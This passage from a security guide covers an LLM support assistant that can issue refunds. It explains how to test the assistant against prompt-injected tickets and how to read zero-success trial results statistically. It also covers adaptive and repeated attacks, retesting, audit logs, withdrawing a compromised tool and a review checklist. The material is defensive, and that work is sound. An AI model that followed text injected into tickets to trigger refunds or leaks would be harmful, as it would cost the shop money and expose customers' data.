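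Public benchmarks are good for comparing published designs, but the shop has to write its own test tickets for its tools. It should keep some private, because public tests may be in a model's training data. Some tickets should also span several requests in one session, since Jing and colleagues warn that many systems look safer in one-shot tests than in realistic sessions.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

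Suppose the developer runs 300 attacks on the assistant and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099`

The bound is about 1%. If the true success rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. For a quick estimate, the developer can divide 3 by the number of trials. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

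A rate of 1% still allows up to 100 successes in 10,000 comparable exposures. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of attacks and the damage each can do. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 monthly tickets contained an attack (an invented figure), a 1% rate would mean about one undeserved refund every ten months, which the shop could probably afford. The shop couldn't accept the same rate for leaks of its whole customer database. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

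The trials also have to be independent, and test attacks often aren't. If the developer wrote 10 attacks and ran each 30 times, the repetitions might nearly always give the same result. In the worst case, the 300 runs count as only 10 trials, and the upper bound is 26%. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 goals and, by default, one wording, so they provide less evidence than 629 independent attacks would.

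The bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test, however many trials the developer runs. A real attacker can study a refusal, change the ticket and look for an attack the developer didn't try. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that attacks which adapt to a defence reveal failures that fixed benchmark attacks miss. The shop should therefore also ask skilled testers to attack the assistant with full knowledge of its design, and count a case as broken if any of their attempts succeeds.

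An attacker can also succeed just by trying many times. If each ticket has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who sends 200 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on tickets per customer and an alert after repeated refusals make this harder. The monthly refund limit matters more, because it restricts the loss no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

### When to test again

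Test results apply only to the version that the developer tested.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests of the model's behaviour, including the wording test |
| New tool | All tests, after an update of the data-flow map |
| Changed description or schema | The wording test, and tasks that use this tool or a similar one |
| Changed tool code | The tool's invariants, and a comparison of the code with the description |
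| Changed permission, role or scope | Invariants, with both forbidden and legitimate calls |
| New data field or source | Label checks, and attacks placed in the new text |

The invariant tests use few enough resources to run after every change. To help ensure that the other tests are run, the host can block startup with any model version or description hash that has no test result on file. This check doesn't detect new code on a supplier's remote server, but running a small set of test tickets every night may.

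### Tracing a call

When a payment looks wrong, the shop needs to find out who asked for it, which rule allowed it and where each value came from. A log entry for the kettle might contain:

```
call      issue_refund, order 55120, line 1, arrived_damaged
user      employee 23, role "support"
session   ticket 4417, opened 10:42
rule      3 (ALLOW), rules version 18
approval  none required
sources   order and line: reader's choice from the customer's
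          order list, after reading ticket 4417
          reason: reader's choice, after reading ticket 4417
          price: order database
versions  model, system prompt, tool description hash
result    paid, 4000 cents, refund R-2093
```

An employee can start from refund number R-2093 in the payment records, find this entry and trace each value back to its source. If the customer had complained about a toaster, the entry would show that the reader made the mistake and that rule 3 worked as written. If the call had used a memory note or a retrieved document, the entry would also need that item's identifier. The log should cover every call in the session, including refused ones, because the decisive mistake may have happened several steps before the payment.

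Once the shop deletes the ticket's text, nobody can check how the reader interpreted the complaint, so the shop should keep the text for at least as long as customers usually take to report a problem.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count insiders as possible attackers because people with access to logs could steal data from them or prevent a rollback. They recommend separating duties. In the shop, a developer who can change the permission rules shouldn't also be able to edit the log.

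### Withdrawing a tool or token

Suppose the shop learns that the company behind `send_email` has had a break-in. It can withdraw the tool in this order:

1. An administrator adds a rule that refuses every call to `send_email`, and the host removes the tool from its list. The rule also covers open sessions, in which the model has already read the description.
2. The administrator revokes the access and refresh tokens. Some access tokens may still work until they expire.
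3. The shop changes any password or key that the tool's server holds. Otherwise an attacker who controls the server could go on using it without any call from the host.
4. The host cancels waiting approvals and scheduled jobs that would use the tool.
5. Staff search the log for calls since the break-in and compare them with the mail service's records. They can't recall an email, but they can warn the customers concerned.
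6. The host isolates memory notes and cached replies that came from the tool.

The last step is easy to forget, and it depends on labels that record where saved data came from. Jing and colleagues warn that rollback becomes much harder when several agents share memory. If the shop later restores the tool, it should review it again and run the full set of tests, as it would for a new tool. Staff should also practise withdrawing a harmless tool, because they may discover that only one person knows where the keys are.

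### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who can put text into the context, and where can data leave? | A data-flow map that is newer than the latest tool |
| Does each tool do only what its description states? | A code review, or test calls compared with the outside service's own records |
| Which limits hold whatever the model proposes? | Invariant tests that fail when the developer removes the check |
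| Whose authority does each call use? | A payment record that names the employee and the assistant, and a refused refund for a temporary worker |
| Can a stranger's text choose an action or change its target? | A list of release rules, with a test of each using a false value |
| What does a person see before approving, and what does the approval cover? | A real prompt, and a test in which the call changes after approval |
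| How well does the assistant work, with and without attacks? | All the joint measures for the current version, with the number of independent trials |
| Do the sandboxes and test environments really block outside connections? | Failed connection attempts from inside each one |
| Can staff trace a payment to its user, rule and data source? | A complete trace of a refund that the reviewer picks at random |
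| How quickly can the shop withdraw a tool or token? | The time from the latest drill, including the expiry of old tokens |
| What has changed since the last full test? | The dates and versions of the model, tools, descriptions and permissions |
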